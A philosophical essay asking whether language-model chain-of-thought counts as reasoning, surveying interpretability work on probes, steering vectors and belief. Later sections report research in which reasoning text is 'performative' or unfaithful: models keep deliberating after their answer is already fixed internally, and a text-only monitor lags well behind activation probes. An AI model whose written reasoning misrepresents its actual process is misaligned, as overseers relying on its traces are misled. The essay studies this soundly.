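Frege's remark about the actor raises a problem for his own sign. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1997), in *Komunikacja i konwencje*, the Polish translation of his essay "Communication and Convention", imagines an actor in a scene with a fire. The actor shouts "Fire!" as convincingly as he can, and perhaps adds something about the smoke. When a real fire breaks out, he shouts the same words to warn the audience, but fails. Frege's sign would not help him, because he would already have been using it as part of the act.

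Davidson denies that the stage itself is a conventional signal that the ordinary rules are off. If there were such a convention, he argues, somebody could invent a symbol for it, and no actor or director would use the symbol. He also argues that no conventional sign could show that a speaker believes what he says, because every liar would use it. An intention to tell the truth can always stay hidden, and he doesn't think convention can tie something hidden to a public act.

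Davidson accepts that people successfully make assertions all the time and that context helps. But he thinks it would be a mistake to infer that the helpful features of the context are conventions. He says we all agree that a horse has to have four legs, and that isn't a convention either.

His target was Michael Dummett, a British philosopher who held that, by a general convention, hearers take anyone who makes a plain statement to intend to utter a true sentence, except in special contexts. In *Assertion and Convention*, Green distinguishes a strong and a weak reading of Dummett's definition of assertion. On the strong reading, anyone who deliberately utters a sentence with a given content asserts that content. Sarcasm refutes this. If you spill lighter fluid over the last of our food in the wilderness and I say "That was brilliant", I haven't asserted that it was brilliant.

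On the weak reading, a speaker asserts something when other people recognise that he is invoking a convention under which his utterance counts as an assertion. This deals with sarcasm and with the play, since nobody who understands what is going on thinks the speaker is invoking the convention. But it makes assertion depend on an audience, which is awkward even in ordinary life. Green, for example, describes somebody who speaks unkind words to the portrait of a rich uncle who left him nothing but the portrait. Silent reasoning has no audience, so when Priya thinks "So platypuses aren't mammals", it can't matter whether other people recognise a convention.

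Even if Dummett is right that conventions settle when somebody in a conversation has made an assertion, this doesn't help much with Broome's marks, because a liar satisfies the conventions as well as an honest person does but lacks the belief. A sentence can also be produced without asserting anything, as when Green's sleepwalker mutters "It's raining outside".

Sentences can be good evidence of beliefs without guaranteeing them. Green suggests that an assertion, appropriately made, may show the belief it expresses. He compares assertions with the signals biologists call handicaps, which are informative because they are hard to fake. Someone who makes an assertion is wrong if it is false, is insincere if she doesn't believe it, and has to defend it when challenged, so people who care about these things tend to assert what they believe. The intermediate steps of a trace are probably not under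 the same pressure. DeepSeek's checker, for example, ignored them.

### The argument from copied strings

The actor, the sleepwalker and the liar suggest an argument against counting chain-of-thought as reasoning on Broome's account:

1. A mark is the reasoner's attitude to a content.
2. Something that lacks the attitude can produce or copy any string that a reasoner can write.
3. So no string settles whether there is a mark behind it.
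4. A trace is a string of tokens.
5. So a trace doesn't settle whether there are any marks behind it.

It is tempting to add a further conclusion, that a model which writes a trace isn't operating on marked contents.

Broome simply uses "mark" to mean an attitude. Someone could prefer a more public notion, on which a mark is a commitment that the writer openly takes on. Green thinks assertion may be something like this. The argument would still hold on this notion, because a sleepwalker takes on no commitments by muttering.

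The claim about copying is also true, since a photocopier can reproduce all five lines of the trace without supposing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* mentions an obsolete label on a bottle, which still presents something as true although nobody is asserting it. But the claim is weaker than it looks, because a copier needs an original. When a model writes several hundred steps towards solving a new competition problem, it is always possible that something with no attitudes wrote them, though that possibility alone is no reason to think it happened.

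A developer might try to get round the argument by adding a special token that means "asserted" and training the model to write it before each line it accepts. The model would probably learn to put the token in the right places. But if someone asked it for a scene in which a schoolgirl proves a theorem, it would presumably put the token in her lines too, for the same reason that Davidson's actor would use Frege's sign. The developer could instead have separate software insert the token whenever some measurement of the model came out a certain way. This might work very well, but the token would then be informative because of how it was connected to the model, just as a fuel gauge is informative because of how it is connected to the tank.

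No written string settles whether there is a mark of attitude behind it, but it doesn't follow that the model has none. Priya can have the words "platypuses lay eggs" running through her head because she believes them, or because they come from an irritating song. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can say "The curfew tolls the knell of parting day" purely for its poetic quality, and one can surely think it for the same reason. Words in the head don't settle what a person believes any more than words on paper do. If that showed that a model doesn't reason, it would also show that Priya doesn't reason when she talks to herself.

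Broome's explicit reasoner has her attitudes before she puts them into words, so he never claims that a marker in a sentence creates the attitude it marks. The objection that words can't create attitudes therefore doesn't count against his account, or against anyone who thinks that a model's attitudes lie somewhere other than in its words.

Geach suggests that a thought may be an assertion by default, and lose this character only when it occurs as part of a more complicated thought. This would make inner speech different from writing. He gives Spinoza's example of a boy who thinks only of a winged horse, knows nothing to rule it out, and so can't help assenting to it. Geach calls this a neat solution but doesn't insist on it, since there may be fatal objections. Even if it is correct, it applies only to thoughts, and the song in Priya's head can be words and a tune with no thought about platypuses.

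A better objection is that Priya has the rest of her mind as well as her words, whereas only text passes from one step of a language model to the next. This is a real difference, but each step depends on the model as well as the text. Two different models will compute different things from the same five lines.

The copying argument depends on comparing different producers of the same string, such as a mathematician and a photocopier. When the producer stays the same, people and models differ. Priya can say the same sentence to herself on two occasions and believe it on only one of them. But the whole context fixes a given model's activations, so if the model has attitudes and these consist in its activations, the same context will always bring the same attitudes. A different model could have different attitudes given the same context.

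### "n is odd" in three places

Take these sentences:

- "Suppose n is odd."
- "A student wrote 'n is odd' without giving a reason."
- "n² is odd, so n is odd."

The words "n is odd" can appear in a supposition, a report about a student, or a conclusion. If n turns out to be even, only the writer who concluded that n is odd has made a mistake about n. On Green's account, someone who supposes that n is odd commits herself to reasoning with that content and seeing what follows. She is sincere if she means to do so, whatever she thinks about n. Someone who reports on the student is committed to a claim about the student, while someone who concludes that n is odd must justify that claim if asked.

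A language model receives the same tokens in each case, apart from small differences in how the software splits text next to a quotation mark. It also looks up the same list of numbers for a given token every time. So the token itself can't carry a mark of the attitude behind it, and any difference has to come from the surrounding text and what the model computes from it.

Making the string longer helps a human reader identify the attitude behind a sentence, but it never removes all doubt. "Suppose" shows that line 1 is a supposition, unless the entire proof appears in a novel, where the character does the supposing and the author needn't. Any text also has a wider setting outside it, like Davidson's theatre, that can change how the words are being used. A language model's setting extends no further than its context. If the prompt were "Write the homework of an imaginary student who has to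 show that n is even", the model might write the same five lines, word for word. A reader who saw only those lines couldn't tell whether they came from this prompt or the original one. The model isn't in that reader's position, because it computes every line from the prompt as well as the preceding lines.

It also doesn't matter much who typed the lines. If a user supplies lines 1 and 2 and the model continues from there, it does the same computation as if it had written them itself, as long as the software presents them in the same form. The copying argument is about who or what produced a string, but Broome's account is about what a reasoner does with contents and attitudes, and a system could do that with sentences it had copied from somebody else.

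The text of a trace is therefore not enough to establish that a model supposes or believes anything, but the argument doesn't rule out that a system using the text does. To find out whether a model merely supposes that n is odd, one would have to see how it uses the sentence. For example, one could stop it after line 2 and ask whether n is odd. If it has only supposed this, it shouldn't answer yes.

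## Where an attitude mark could lie inside a language model

A language model first turns a sentence into numbers, and what it can do with the sentence depends on how it does so. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017.

### How a transformer encodes "n is odd"

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a plain account of the process. For the first line of the trace, "Suppose n is odd.", it goes roughly like this:

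1. Software splits the line into tokens, and the model looks up a vector for each one. A vector here is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which the model learned in training and which doesn't yet depend on the sentence.
2. The model updates every vector using a mechanism known as attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. To update "odd", it scores "Suppose", "n", "is" and "odd" itself for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds a weighted mix of vectors computed from those four tokens.
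3. A small neural network transforms each token's vector separately.
4. Steps 2 and 3 make up one layer. The model repeats them through dozens of layers, and the vectors at each stage are its activations.
5. From the last token's vector in the last layer, the model computes the probabilities of the next token.

In symbols, step 2 for "odd" is:

new vector = old vector + w₁v(Suppose) + w₂v(n) + w₃v(is) + w₄v(odd), where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

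The s's are the relevance scores. For example, if "Suppose" scores 2 and the other tokens score 0, "Suppose" gets a weight of about 0.71 and supplies most of what the model adds to "odd". If the sentence began with "therefore" instead, the model would add something else. So the activations for "n is odd" differ between a supposition and a conclusion, although the words are the same.

This difference by itself is very little evidence of an attitude mark, since the activations would also change after "Yesterday" or "Dear Sir". We would also need to show that some part of the difference functions as a mark.

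Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. When the model has written "so n is" in line 3 and needs the next word, everything relevant about line 1 has to reach the vector for "is". The model can't change the activations of line 1 once the proof has discharged the supposition, so any record that the supposition is over must lie in the activations of later tokens.

### Words, patterns and roles

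The word "Suppose" is the most obvious candidate for the mark. The string alone can't settle which attitude lies behind it, but inside a model the word has activations that the model can attend back to from any later line. The model might look back at "Suppose" whenever the attitude matters, without ever recording on "n is odd" that this is a supposition. Someone who examined only the activations for "n is odd" would then find no mark, though the model was keeping track of the supposition. Information can be spread across tokens in this way. When Boppana and colleagues tried to read a model's final answer from its activations partway through a trace, probes that looked at one token did about as well as chance, while probes that pooled many tokens succeeded.

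A second candidate is a pattern in the activations. Researchers usually look for a direction, a vector such that the further an activation lies along it, the more of some property the sentence has. For truth, Herrmann and Levinstein describe a mechanism that would internally tag a sentence as true or false and use the tag to determine what the model writes. A supposition tag would work the same way but mark a sentence as supposed.

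The third candidate is the sentence's functional role in later steps. If the model derives consequences from "n is odd", declines to answer "odd" when asked about n, and stops using the sentence after reaching a contradiction, then the sentence functions as a supposition, whatever the model's activations.

These candidates are compatible. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which interacts with the rest of the system, from the information it bears. An activation pattern could be the vehicle of a supposition because of its role in later steps, just as a piece of metal is a key because of what it opens. On Broome's account the mark is the attitude itself, so a pattern that made no difference to anything couldn't be a mark.

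### What a pattern would have to do

Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To assess this, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb at all. Harding proposes three criteria for when activations represent a property:

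- they carry information about it;
- the system uses that information to do its task;
- they could, at least in principle, misrepresent it, as they would with "waltzes".

Herrmann and Levinstein give four conditions for a representation to be like a belief, and say that all four come in degrees. It should be accurate on questions where we'd expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, which means it stays the same when a sentence is rephrased and also works for logical combinations of sentences. It should be uniform across subjects, and the model should use it as a belief to decide what to write.

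Neither set of criteria is about suppositions, but both adapt fairly easily. For a pattern to count as the mark in ⟨n is odd; supposition⟩, I expect it to do the following.

A probe should be able to detect the mark across many contents. If it was trained on suppositions about numbers, it should also pick out suppositions about trains to Leeds, and it should treat "Let n be odd" like "Suppose n is odd". Probes for truth have generalized poorly. Herrmann and Levinstein tested a 2023 method that could tell true sentences from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear classifiers still don't capture reliable directions for truth.

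The mark should stay attached to the right content. By line 3, the context contains "n is odd", which is supposed, "n² is odd", which depends on the supposition, and "n² is even", which comes from the prompt. A signal that the text contains a supposition somewhere isn't enough. Neither list includes this requirement. It comes from Broome's notation, which gives each content its own mark.

Altering the mark should change later steps. If somebody changed the pattern on line 1 from supposed to accepted and left the words alone, the model should start to treat n as odd. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that it is hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because a truthful model and a deceptive one would use the same belief to write different things. Supposition may be easier to test, since logic specifies a good deal about what should follow from one.

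Finally, it should be able to be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether this needs to be a separate criterion. Harding includes it because misrepresentation helps explain a model's failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is redundant for representations of truth, because any of them could assign the wrong truth value.

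It isn't obvious what it would mean for an attitude mark to be wrong, because the mark is the attitude and not a report of it. If line 1 began with "Suppose" but the model had the pattern for acceptance, the model would have accepted that n is odd. Students make this kind of mistake when they suppose something on page 1 and forget by page 3 that they were only supposing it. If the pattern for supposing had to be present whenever the word "Suppose" was, and only then, it would probably just be detecting the word.

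### Chalmers's thought log

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposes a research programme that would answer most of these questions if it succeeded. It would explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, including supposition and intention. Chalmers argues that researchers must identify propositions as well as active concepts, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". They must also identify the system's attitude to the proposition, since the same proposition could be a goal, a model of the world, a probability or a supposition.

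His central challenge is "thought logging", which means building a system that lists another system's attitudes over time. His example for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A log of the five-line trace might read:

- Accept: n² is even.
- Suppose: n is odd.
- Judge, under the supposition: n² is odd.
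- Judge: n is not odd.
- Goal: check the case n = 6.

Chalmers would also like "reason logging", which links each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. Such a log would come close to showing what Broome's account requires, which is that premise-attitudes cause a conclusion-attitude. It wouldn't show whether the model was following a rule or was conscious of anything. Chalmers thinks logging consciousness would be harder still.

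He allows "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind, to avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds. In this sense a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This makes the research easier to start, but a thermostat, like the loaded die, has far less than Broome's account requires.

Chalmers sees obstacles to every current method. A standard probe needs separate training for each proposition, and the trainer must know when that proposition is true. This works for a board game but doesn't obviously extend to goals, because nobody has independent information about what the system's goals are. Chain-of-thought is already in sentences, which sometimes state attitudes, but it is often inaccurate about what the model computes and leaves a lot out. Philosophers also have no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content.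 Chalmers expects the programme to take decades.

For suppositions, an experimenter seems able to get around the lack of independent information by writing "Suppose" in front of a sentence, but the probe may then learn to detect the word. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to test the probe on suppositions without the word, and on text that contains the word but expresses no supposition.

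### Fact, fiction and possibility

Several experiments look for an internal difference between what is the case and what might be or isn't. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, used sentences in four categories: probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible and with yesterday inconceivable. They ran pairs of sentences from different categories through 11 models and recorded the activations at the full stop. For each two categories they subtracted one activation from the other and averaged the differences:

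v = mean of (activation for the first sentence − activation for the second)

To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along v. They built the vectors from one dataset and tested them on three others, some with deliberately misleading pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words. In models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors matched or beat the probability the model gave to the whole sentence, sometimes by a wide margin. Smaller models did worse.

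This is good evidence of a pattern that can be read across different contents, and Lepori and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that adding the vectors changes what a model writes. But plausibility is a property of the content. People can suppose something ordinary, such as that someone chills a drink with ice, and they can believe something impossible by mistake. A vector for plausibility therefore can't be the mark that separates supposing from believing.

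*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) comes closer to attitudes because it varies the frame around a claim. It compares a model's internal representation of factuality after different conversations. The representation changed strongly when the conversation suggested that the model had been playing a role, but hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. It changed somewhat more after a story in which a language model with the same name as the tested model became conscious, but still much less than after role-play.

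An explicit fictional frame seems to keep a story's contents out of what the model represents as fact, as the word "Suppose" should. But the researchers used only two stories, and the result suggests that fictional contents lack a mark of fact, not that they have their own mark. The shifts after role-play also count against uniformity, because a probe fitted before the role-play might misread the same model afterwards.

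Some experiments measure words instead of activations. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) asks a model whether a named thing, such as a mineral or a river, is real, and starts the model's answer with "It is". The score is P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional)), computed from next-word probabilities. This shows what the model would answer, which is part of the functional role, but not where the difference lies inside the model. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, found that models' use of expressions for certainty and possibility in controlled stories was limited and not robust. If that carries over to traces, a missing "might" is weak evidence that the model has no internal pattern for doubt.

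The Trilemma study sorts statements into true, false and neither, depending on whether the model's knowledge supports the statement, its negation or neither. "n is odd" would fall under neither, since there is no particular n, whereas a probe with only two options would have to label it true or false. But a claim about the number of stars in the galaxy would also fall under neither, even if nobody were supposing it.

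### Kinds of reasoning step

Researchers have also looked for patterns in activations that go with particular types of step in a trace. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, collected traces for 500 tasks in ten categories from three small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. GPT-4o labelled the passages by type. For each type, they averaged the activations over its passages and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. They called the result a steering vector, because adding it to the activations as the model writes should push it towards that type of step.

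They then tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding the backtracking vector made the models abandon their current approach more often, and subtracting it made them do so less often. The vectors for expressing uncertainty and for testing examples also worked in both directions. These results meet the requirement that altering a pattern changes later steps, and the variety of tasks suggests that the patterns aren't tied to one subject.

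The types don't correspond to attitudes, however. The label "deduction" covers any conclusion drawn from the model's "current approach and assumptions". Lines 2 and 3 of the five-line trace would both get this label, though line 2 follows only under a supposition. Venhoff and colleagues also left deduction out of the steering experiments, because ordinary models do about as much of it as reasoning models. Each vector is also an average over hundreds of different contents, so a backtracking vector can't show which claim the model is giving up.

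At least one pattern behind backtracking is more than a preference for words like "wait". *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) extracted a steering vector for backtracking from a base model and checked which words it favoured directly. The vector didn't favour backtracking words, yet it caused backtracking when the researchers added it to the version of the model trained to reason. Vectors from later layers did favour those words, but they were less effective at causing backtracking.

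Other patterns do appear to track words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-describes a model's activations using a few active units, or features, out of a very large set. Many features correspond to something a person can name. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of these features switched on when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. For each of the rest, the researchers found non-reasoning text that switched the feature on and paraphrases of real reasoning that switched it off. Features like these fail on coherence and probably on readability.

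*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature for "would have" and similar hypothetical phrases. Turning it up filled a description of photosynthesis with conditionals. This doesn't show that the model was supposing anything, since someone can write "would have" in every sentence without doing so.

The result closest to an attitude concerns the answers a model proposes partway through a trace, from which it often backtracks. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a word such as "Wait" or "Hmm" follows at least half of these proposals. It identifies one direction for the model's confidence and another for its commitment to a proposed answer. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.028, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Adding or subtracting either direction when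 the model proposes an answer changed the probability of backtracking.

Confidence in an answer and commitment to it can therefore vary separately, just as a person can commit to a working answer she isn't sure of. The intervention also applies to one proposal, so it partly links an attitude to a content. But the researchers measured commitment by the probability that the next word is a backtracking word, so their test of the inner pattern relies on a marker in the text.

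A mark of supposition would also have to be active after the model has written "Suppose n is odd", so a pattern that only predicts a supposition wouldn't qualify. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports that the features that predict what a model will do differ in important ways from those that detect what it has already done. Venhoff and colleagues averaged over the token just before each passage as well as the passage itself, so their vectors may mix the two.

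### Keeping each attitude with its content

None of these experiments shows how a model could keep two attitudes apart when both are active. On some accounts of inference, how the model stores them also matters. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) describes a view on which a transition between thoughts is an inference only if a built-in rule applies to the thoughts because of their structure. Broome's rules also treat the content and the mark as separate parts. If a model blended content and mark so that nothing in it could separate them, it would be hard to see how one rule could apply to everything it supposes.

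Work on binding offers a model of how this separation might work. Chalmers describes experiments from 2023 and 2024 by Feng, Steinhardt and colleagues on texts about which people live in which countries. One probe picks out the names in the activations and another the countries. A third matches each name with its country to give a proposition such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The third probe works because the activations for a name and its country share values in a particular part of the vector, which the researchers call the binding subspace. In 2025, Chalmers considered the method suggestive but still highly regimented.

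The same design could test attitudes. A prompt might contain a supposition, a statement presented as given and a claim quoted from a student. If the model binds attitudes to contents as it binds countries to people, a probe should recover all three pairings. Swapping the values in the binding subspace should then make the model treat the student's claim as the supposition. In the country experiments, though, the text names each country. In the trace, nothing in "n² is even" shows that the writer accepts it, so the model would have to bind that content to an attitude the text doesn't name.

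## Whether a model believes the statements it writes while reasoning

The third line of the five-line trace begins "But n² is even". The words carry no marker except their plain form, and readers take them to express a belief because the prompt supplied the claim and the proof relies on it. Whether the model believes the claim depends on whether something in the model functions as a belief.

A belief has a characteristic functional role. Evidence for a proposition tends to produce belief in it, and evidence against the proposition tends to remove that belief. The belief leads to other beliefs and, together with the believer's goals, to action. For example, Priya looks up her train and comes to believe that it leaves at ten. She works out that she must be out of the house by half past nine, and she goes because she wants to catch the train.

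This definition doesn't require a feeling of conviction, so it leaves open whether a language model could have beliefs. But a model working on a maths problem only writes, and it would write that n² is even whether it believed this or only copied it from the prompt.

### Positions on belief in language models

People who use chatbots often talk about what the chatbot thinks. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) treat this habit as some evidence that models have mental states, though other facts could defeat it. Their view, which they call modest inflationism, allows talk of beliefs and desires, since a system may not need much to have them, but advises much more caution about consciousness. On one undemanding account, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, to believe p is to have an internal state that has p as its content and plays the usual causal role of a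 belief.

Most of their paper is a reply to arguments for dismissing such talk. One argument is that models fail on small variations of tasks they seem to have mastered, like a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a failure counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters, which is more like bad eyesight than bad thinking. People also fail in odd ways. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer without noticing that it was Noah who took them.

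The other argument is that a model only predicts the next token, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it writes. But an explanation in terms of Priya's brain cells doesn't usually compete with one in terms of her beliefs. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is also a logic problem. And the token explanation fits anything a model could write, so it is very little help in predicting what the model will write next.

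These replies show that models could have beliefs, but not that any line of a trace expresses one. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make a bolder argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise. They argue that we reliably and literally say that models answer questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Whatever justifies saying that models answer questions therefore also justifies saying that they have beliefs and intentions. The argument works better for a model's final answer than for its trace, because line 2 doesn't answer anybody's question.

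*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the best-known case for doubting that models believe what they write. Shanahan imagines Alice asking her friend Bob and a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob could look at a map, ask somebody or argue the point, and he would change his mind if he turned out to be wrong. Shanahan thinks that belief in the full sense requires this ability to tell truth from falsehood. On this account, the bare language model only models which words tend to follow which. It writes that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire in the same way it writes that Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon, and the difference between fiction and fact matters only to its users. Wikipedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks that Wikipedia literally knows it.

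Shanahan allows that a larger system built around a model might have beliefs, if it could revise them in the light of evidence. He was writing before reasoning models, when most chatbots could only exchange text with users. Developers now also build agents that run code and act on the results, and such a system at least receives evidence that its last claim was false. The five-line trace receives no such evidence, but it hardly needs any, because it isn't about a particular n that could be checked.

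He finds it harder to say whether models reason than whether they believe, because modus ponens is valid whatever the premises are about. From "all squirgles are splonky" and "Gilfred is a squirgle" it follows that Gilfred is splonky. Broome can't separate the two questions, because on his account a step that ends in a belief needs a believer. If models have no beliefs, they can't do reasoning that ends in belief.

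Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, take a practical view based on Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, on which a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. If we know two of a system's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often guess the third. For example, if we know that a dog wants food and we see it run to the kitchen, we can guess that it believes there is food there. It is unclear what language models want, and in a plain conversation their only actions are their statements, so we can't catch them doing something that contradicts what they say.

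Models' beliefs also seem to change with the context. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini, in its instructions, that it was Qwen, a rival model. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity, and concluded that the instruction had probably changed what the model believed about itself. Telling it "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. They also tried prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, one of which casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. Gemini answered that one with stage directions about its posture. After MASK prompts, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini when told to stop role-playing. So prompts that look much alike may differ in whether they give a model a belief or only get it to play a role.

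This instability is the main reason Goldstein and Levinstein, whose view Millière and Buckner also report, hesitate to credit models with full beliefs, although they think models have internal representations. But a trace takes place in one context, so a belief that n² is even could disappear after the answer and still be enough for the proof. It matters more whether the belief holds steady as the text grows. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, say that we can reliably read a context as a trace of reasoning only if the model's underlying belief changes consistently with it. They criticise earlier tests for using questions with known answers, because a model may fail those through lack of skill rather than inconsistency.

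Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for belief that apply here: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The methods for checking them don't work well. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) asks whether models have beliefs and how to measure them, but its measurements went badly. Probes for truth perform poorly on negated sentences, and Millière and Buckner suggest that the probes may have learned to detect simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia. Degrees of belief are no easier to measure. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street object that a model's stated confidence varies with random sampling, and that the probability of a token isn't the same as confidence in a proposition.

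Accuracy is an awkward test for a trace because some statements, unlike "Paris is the capital of France," are true only within the problem. A model that accepts "n² is even" in such a problem is behaving correctly, but no list of facts will confirm this.

### Expressing a belief or adding a premise

The model could believe line 3 in two ways. One is that the line expresses a belief the model already had. On this view, the model came to accept that n² is even when it processed the prompt, and its activations represented this before it wrote "But". The sentence then plays the same role for the model as "Platypuses lay eggs" plays for Priya when she talks to herself.

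Or the model might come to believe the line by writing it. Some philosophers think that beliefs are sentences in an inner language, held in a "belief box". Priya believes that platypuses lay eggs if a sentence with that meaning is in her box. The box is a metaphor, and a sentence is in it if it has the functional role of a belief, which means that it is available as a premise and guides action. A model's context looks a little like a belief box that everyone can read. Once "n is not odd" is in it, every later step can use it.

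The two views differ when the model writes something new. Suppose it multiplies 47 by 83 and writes "47 × 80 = 3,760", then "47 × 3 = 141", then "so the total is 3,901". It may have had no state corresponding to 3,760 until it reached that line. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, studied multi-step arithmetic and concluded that models compute answers in stages as they write. That favours the belief-box view for partial results, or at least counts against the idea that the text only reports what the model had worked out beforehand.

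The views also differ about errors that arise by chance, since the software draws each token at random. Suppose that after "4k²+4k+1, which is" the model gives "odd" a probability of 0.95 and "even" 0.03, and the software draws "even". If lines express beliefs, this line is a slip, like saying "left" when you mean "right". If writing a line puts it in the belief box, the model now believes that the square is even because of a random draw. Broome couldn't count this as reasoning, since the premise-attitudes would not have caused the conclusion-attitude.

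A more serious problem for the belief box is that models build on all sorts of sentences, including fiction and mistakes. A model writing a detective story will keep chapter five consistent with the key being under the mat in chapter one. Gemini, playing the secret service agent, stood to attention for the President and gave him its word that the documents were secure, but Smith and colleagues doubt that it believed it was in that situation. If someone edits a wrong line into a trace, the model may carry it through to the end.

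A model may still believe a mistaken statement it writes, because people often reason from false beliefs. The harder cases are mistakes the model would reject if asked directly. Smith and colleagues mention that if a researcher forces a model to write a falsehood, a detector of known falsehoods might go off. A person in that position would be saying something she didn't believe, even if she then went along with it.

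In the trace, line 2 builds on "n is odd" just as line 3 builds on "n² is even", but nobody would say the model believes n is odd. So a model doesn't necessarily believe a statement just because the statement is available as a premise. Similarly, a lawyer can spend a week arguing from her client's innocence without believing in it.

But she doesn't rely on it elsewhere, for example by lending him her car. This suggests a better test of whether a model believes a line in its trace, which is whether the model also relies on that line outside the argument. "n is not odd" passes, because the model goes on to tell the user that n is even. "4k²+4k+1 is odd" would pass if the model gave the same answer when a user asked about that expression in another conversation. Nobody has checked this for most lines in a long trace, and the text alone supports at most the claim that the model uses them as premises.

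### Reading the answer before the text gives it

If a model already holds a belief when it writes it down, it should be possible to detect that belief beforehand. *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain-of-Thought* tried to measure whether older models track and update beliefs as they write. Its preliminary experiments found nothing measurable, but none of the models had been trained to reason. *Reasoning Theater*, by Boppana and colleagues, is a much larger study of two strong reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

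They gave the models four-option multiple-choice questions. Some came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and others from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in a trace they tried to tell which option the model would finally choose, in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations for the trace so far and gave a probability to each option. Boppana and colleagues trained it on MMLU traces that they had cut off at random points, and then tested it on new questions from both sets.
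- For a forced answer, they stopped the trace and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text and named the answer the trace had settled on, or replied "N/A" if it hadn't settled on one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first step, but the monitor could not identify the answer until much later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved over the trace. To quantify this, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose. When a probe is right from the start, its accuracy has little room to rise, so the monitor's curve is much steeper. A difference near zero means that the answer became readable from the text and from the activations at about the same rate.

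| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call a model's reasoning text "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer can be read from its activations. In one example, R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. A probe on its activations was over 90% confident of the answer before the trace began, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On another question, about the output of a line of Python, the probe first predicted the answer for Python 2. At step 38 the model began writing about the differences in Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed along with the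 text.

Hard questions produced less theatre than easy ones but did not always eliminate it, since GPT-OSS still scored 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond. Model size also mattered. For the smallest model in the R1 family, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A small model may have to work out answers that a large model recalls from memory.

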